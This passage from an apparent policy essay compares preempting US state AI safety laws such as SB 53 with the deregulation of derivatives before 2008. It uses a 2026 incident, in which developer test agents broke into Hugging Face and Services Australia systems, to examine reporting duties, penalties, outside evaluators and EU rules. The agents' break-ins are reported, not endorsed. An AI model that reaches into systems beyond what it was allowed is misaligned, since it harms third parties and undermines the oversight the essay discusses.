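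| Rules in force | Report if nobody is hurt | Report if a patient is injured | Maximum penalty for not reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| State safety laws as they stand | Probably none | To California within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; to New York within 72 hours | California: $1 million. New York: $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation |
| 2025 House moratorium | None | None that a state could enforce | None |
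| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | To the federal government within 15 days | To the federal government within 15 days | $1 million for each day of delay |
| Voluntary federal arrangements alone | None | None | None |

If nobody is hurt, the moratorium would make almost no difference, because California's law and New York's, which closely follows it, would probably not require a report anyway. The moratorium would matter if somebody were injured, because the developer could stay silent about an incident that both states now require it to report within days.

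The Obernolte–Trahan draft would preempt the state laws but require a report even if nobody is hurt. California could not use the draft's exception for rules about released models, because the developer had not released this agent. Preemption with a federal replacement would leave the public better informed about this kind of incident than it is now, as long as the federal agency enforced the reporting requirement.

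SB 53's incident reports go to the state, not to the hospital. State data-breach laws generally make the organisation that holds personal data responsible for notifying the people affected. But a hospital cannot report a break-in it has not noticed, so it would depend on the developer to tell it. In 2026 the developers did notify the organisations they knew about, though OpenAI took 29 days to notify Services Australia.

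The voluntary federal framework gives the government access to new models shortly before their release, but a break-in during testing may happen months earlier. Federal officials would probably still hear about a notorious break-in. Lindsay told the August hearing that OpenAI had begun sharing lessons from the Hugging Face incident with government AI institutes in the United States and Britain. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* describes a growing Federal Trade Commission inquiry into the major developers' cybersecurity and reports that companies are starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework from President Trump.

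These arrangements are least reliable when only the developer knows about an incident. The Commerce Department has already forced one company to withdraw its best models, which gives developers a reason to cooperate with officials but also a reason not to disclose an embarrassing break-in.

If the clock for reporting the Medicare breach had started on August 12, a 72-hour deadline would have passed on August 15 and a 15-day deadline on August 27. OpenAI emailed Services Australia about two weeks after the second deadline. If the June draft had been law and OpenAI had told the US government no sooner than it told Australia, the maximum penalty would have been about $14 million. Federal officials would also have had to pass the news on to Australia, because the draft's reports would go to American authorities. On Cal OES's reading of SB 53, California would have had no right to a report.

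### Six functions compared

The table compares what was missing for derivatives before 2008 with what state AI safety laws now provide. The last column assumes a broad moratorium like the House version, with no federal replacement.

| Function | Missing for derivatives | Supplied by state AI safety laws | Left after preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information for regulators | A general duty to report trades and positions | Published safety frameworks and model reports, incident reports, summaries of internal risk, protection for employees who raise concerns | Voluntary disclosure, outside evaluators, reports to the EU |
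| Reserves or insurance | A general rule that sellers hold capital or margin | Nothing | Nothing, and states could not enforce new AI-specific rules |
| Safety standards | Limits on how much risk a seller could take on | A duty to follow a framework that the developer writes | Developers' own policies and EU rules |
| Enforcement | A regulator for the market as a whole | Civil penalties, which a state can seek in court | State and federal lawsuits under general law |
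| Liability to injured people | A practical claim for outsiders hurt by the crisis | Very little directly | Ordinary tort law, if the statute spares it |
| Time until repair | Twelve years from the CFMA to the first binding duties on dealers | State legislatures can amend their laws every year | Until Congress acts or the moratorium ends |

Preempting state AI laws would come closest to repeating the derivatives episode by leaving the public without information about risks. AIG disclosed almost nothing about its riskiest swaps until 2007, and a developer without disclosure duties could disclose as little about its agents. SB 53's protection for employees is particularly valuable because it lets an engineer who thinks the company has misclassified an incident go to the authorities, while the other channels depend on the developer's judgement of what it must report. The House moratorium would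 probably have blocked that protection along with the reporting duties.

Preemption would not remove any reserve requirement, because neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires a developer to carry insurance or set money aside. California's maximum penalty is $1 million, a thousandth of the $1 billion in damage at which SB 53 classifies a risk as catastrophic. A developer could therefore cause far more harm than it could pay for, as AIG did. States at least had insurance law available for some swaps, but they would have to write new rules for AI, and a moratorium would stop them from enforcing any that singled out AI.

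Preempting SB 53 would currently do little to weaken safety standards, because the law "does not prescribe any particular standards," according to the California Assembly's analysis. But the state could no longer penalise a developer for ignoring its own framework. Officials could still sue a company for breaking a public promise, though a company that didn't have to publish a framework could avoid that risk by making no promises.

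California is moving towards stricter rules. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, as Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. He also signed a law creating a framework for independent safety assessments, according to Manteca Bulletin's *Newsom signs McNerney’s bill to assess potential AI safety risks*. In November the state took its next steps towards mandatory standards, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If these standards take effect, a later preemption statute would remove much more state law than one passed today.

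Most of the remaining enforcement and liability would come from general law. Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53's penalties, so an injured person cannot sue under it. The House moratorium exempted laws that treat AI like other technology, so a hospital could probably still have sued a developer for negligence. At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan asked who should be liable when an AI agent breaks into a computer without a human attacker. Computer-crime laws usually require intent, which is hard to show in such a case. Negligence law applies more easily, because the hospital would need to prove only that the developer was careless and that this caused the harm.

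General law also survived the CFMA, but fraud law did little to restrain AIG, which believed it would never have to pay. Negligence law is better suited to a developer that sincerely believes its test environment is secure, but a plaintiff has to show what the developer knew and what precautions were reasonable. Published frameworks and incident reports can help provide that evidence, so removing the disclosure laws would weaken negligence claims even if Congress left tort law alone.

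The states' clearest advantage is in fixing laws that do not work. The Hugging Face incident became public in July, and within two months Newsom had ordered new regulations. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes further bills, introduced in December, on independent oversight of developers and on self-improving AI systems. The legislature may not pass them, and haste can produce bad law. Still, the House moratorium would have kept California from enforcing most such changes until 2035.

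Congress can also act quickly, though the best examples involve removing state law. Fu and Phillips-Robins recount that Congress overrode Vermont's labelling rule for genetically modified food less than a month after the rule took effect. Federal safety regulation tends to take longer. Until the 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Idaho had a fatal reactor accident in 1961 and Michigan had a partial meltdown in 1966, but Congress did not vote to create a separate safety regulator until 1974.

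### Reasons to expect a worse gap

The people an AI model harms may have no dealings with its developer. Goldman Sachs had a contract with AIG, so it could demand collateral as the value of the mortgage securities fell. Hugging Face and Services Australia had no agreement with OpenAI about the tests and did not know they were taking place, so they could not set conditions in advance or ask for collateral. Many people who lost jobs and homes in the financial crisis had never traded a swap either, but AIG's counterparties had some power to protect themselves and a strong reason to watch AIG. With AI, public rules have to provide more of that protection and oversight.

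A moratorium like the 2025 version would also displace much more law than the CFMA did, including state rules on the use of AI in areas such as hiring and political advertising. The voluntary federal arrangements for new models do not address those uses, so some of the gaps would be unrelated to catastrophic risk. The narrower FRONTIER Act would avoid most of this problem.

The harm might also come sooner than it did with derivatives, where AIG failed more than seven years after the CFMA became law. AI agents have already broken into other organisations' systems, and ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) records further incidents at other companies after the one at Hugging Face. None is known to have hurt anybody, but Congress would still be preempting state law after the warnings had begun, as it did after LTCM nearly collapsed in 1998.

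### Checks that the swaps market lacked

Whether outsiders can see what happens inside AI companies matters more than how many companies there are. Only a few develop the most capable models, so an informed regulator or journalist can follow all of them. But a small group of institutions also dominated the swaps market, and it was still opaque.

AI companies have begun giving some outside evaluators inside access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the Hugging Face incident with Redwood Research, and much of what the public knows about the agents' conduct comes from their report. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four outside assessors, described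 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR has shown some independence in its new role. Its November review of Anthropic's August risk report found that the company had understated how much its research was accelerating.

These evaluators need the companies' consent, which can limit what they examine, as it did in the Hugging Face review. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited the investigators to 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, although it had detected irregular behaviour in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, praised their report but said it left out OpenAI's organisational failures. A state investigator with a subpoena can decide what to ask without the company's agreement.

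The European Union is a stronger check because its powers are compulsory. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that developers had to report the Hugging Face incident under European law, even though Cal OES thought it fell outside California's. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

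If Congress preempted state safety laws, American developers that sell in Europe would still face the European rules. But Herbosch warns that future incidents may not be reportable under them. The Next Web also reported, in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026), that some lawyers think a research exemption covers internal testing, which is where the 2026 break-ins happened. European officials have no duty to share what they learn with an American state, and Americans cannot vote to change the rules. If Congress overrode California because one state should not set national policy, it would be odd to then rely on the European Union to set it.

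That objection to California still has some force. But because California's disclosure rules provide information to the whole country, Congress could remove nearly all mandatory reporting on frontier AI safety by preempting two or three statutes. Preempting the old gambling laws caused no similar loss of information, because those laws never gave anyone a national view of the swaps market.

Thierer is right that federal agencies are better placed than states to judge the most dangerous capabilities. An emergency-management office in Sacramento starts with little expertise and has to build it. Bullock, who opposes broad preemption, agrees that the federal government would ideally be the main regulator of frontier AI development. Federal expertise is a good reason to create a federal regime, but a poor one for removing state reporting duties before that regime exists, because federal experts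 also need the reported information.

SB 53 already lets Cal OES accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own, and a developer that meets the federal standard then satisfies California's requirement. Even without a preemption statute, a good enough federal standard could therefore spare developers from reporting the same incident twice. In August, Snow told legislators that the federal government had yet to produce a national framework for catastrophic AI risk.
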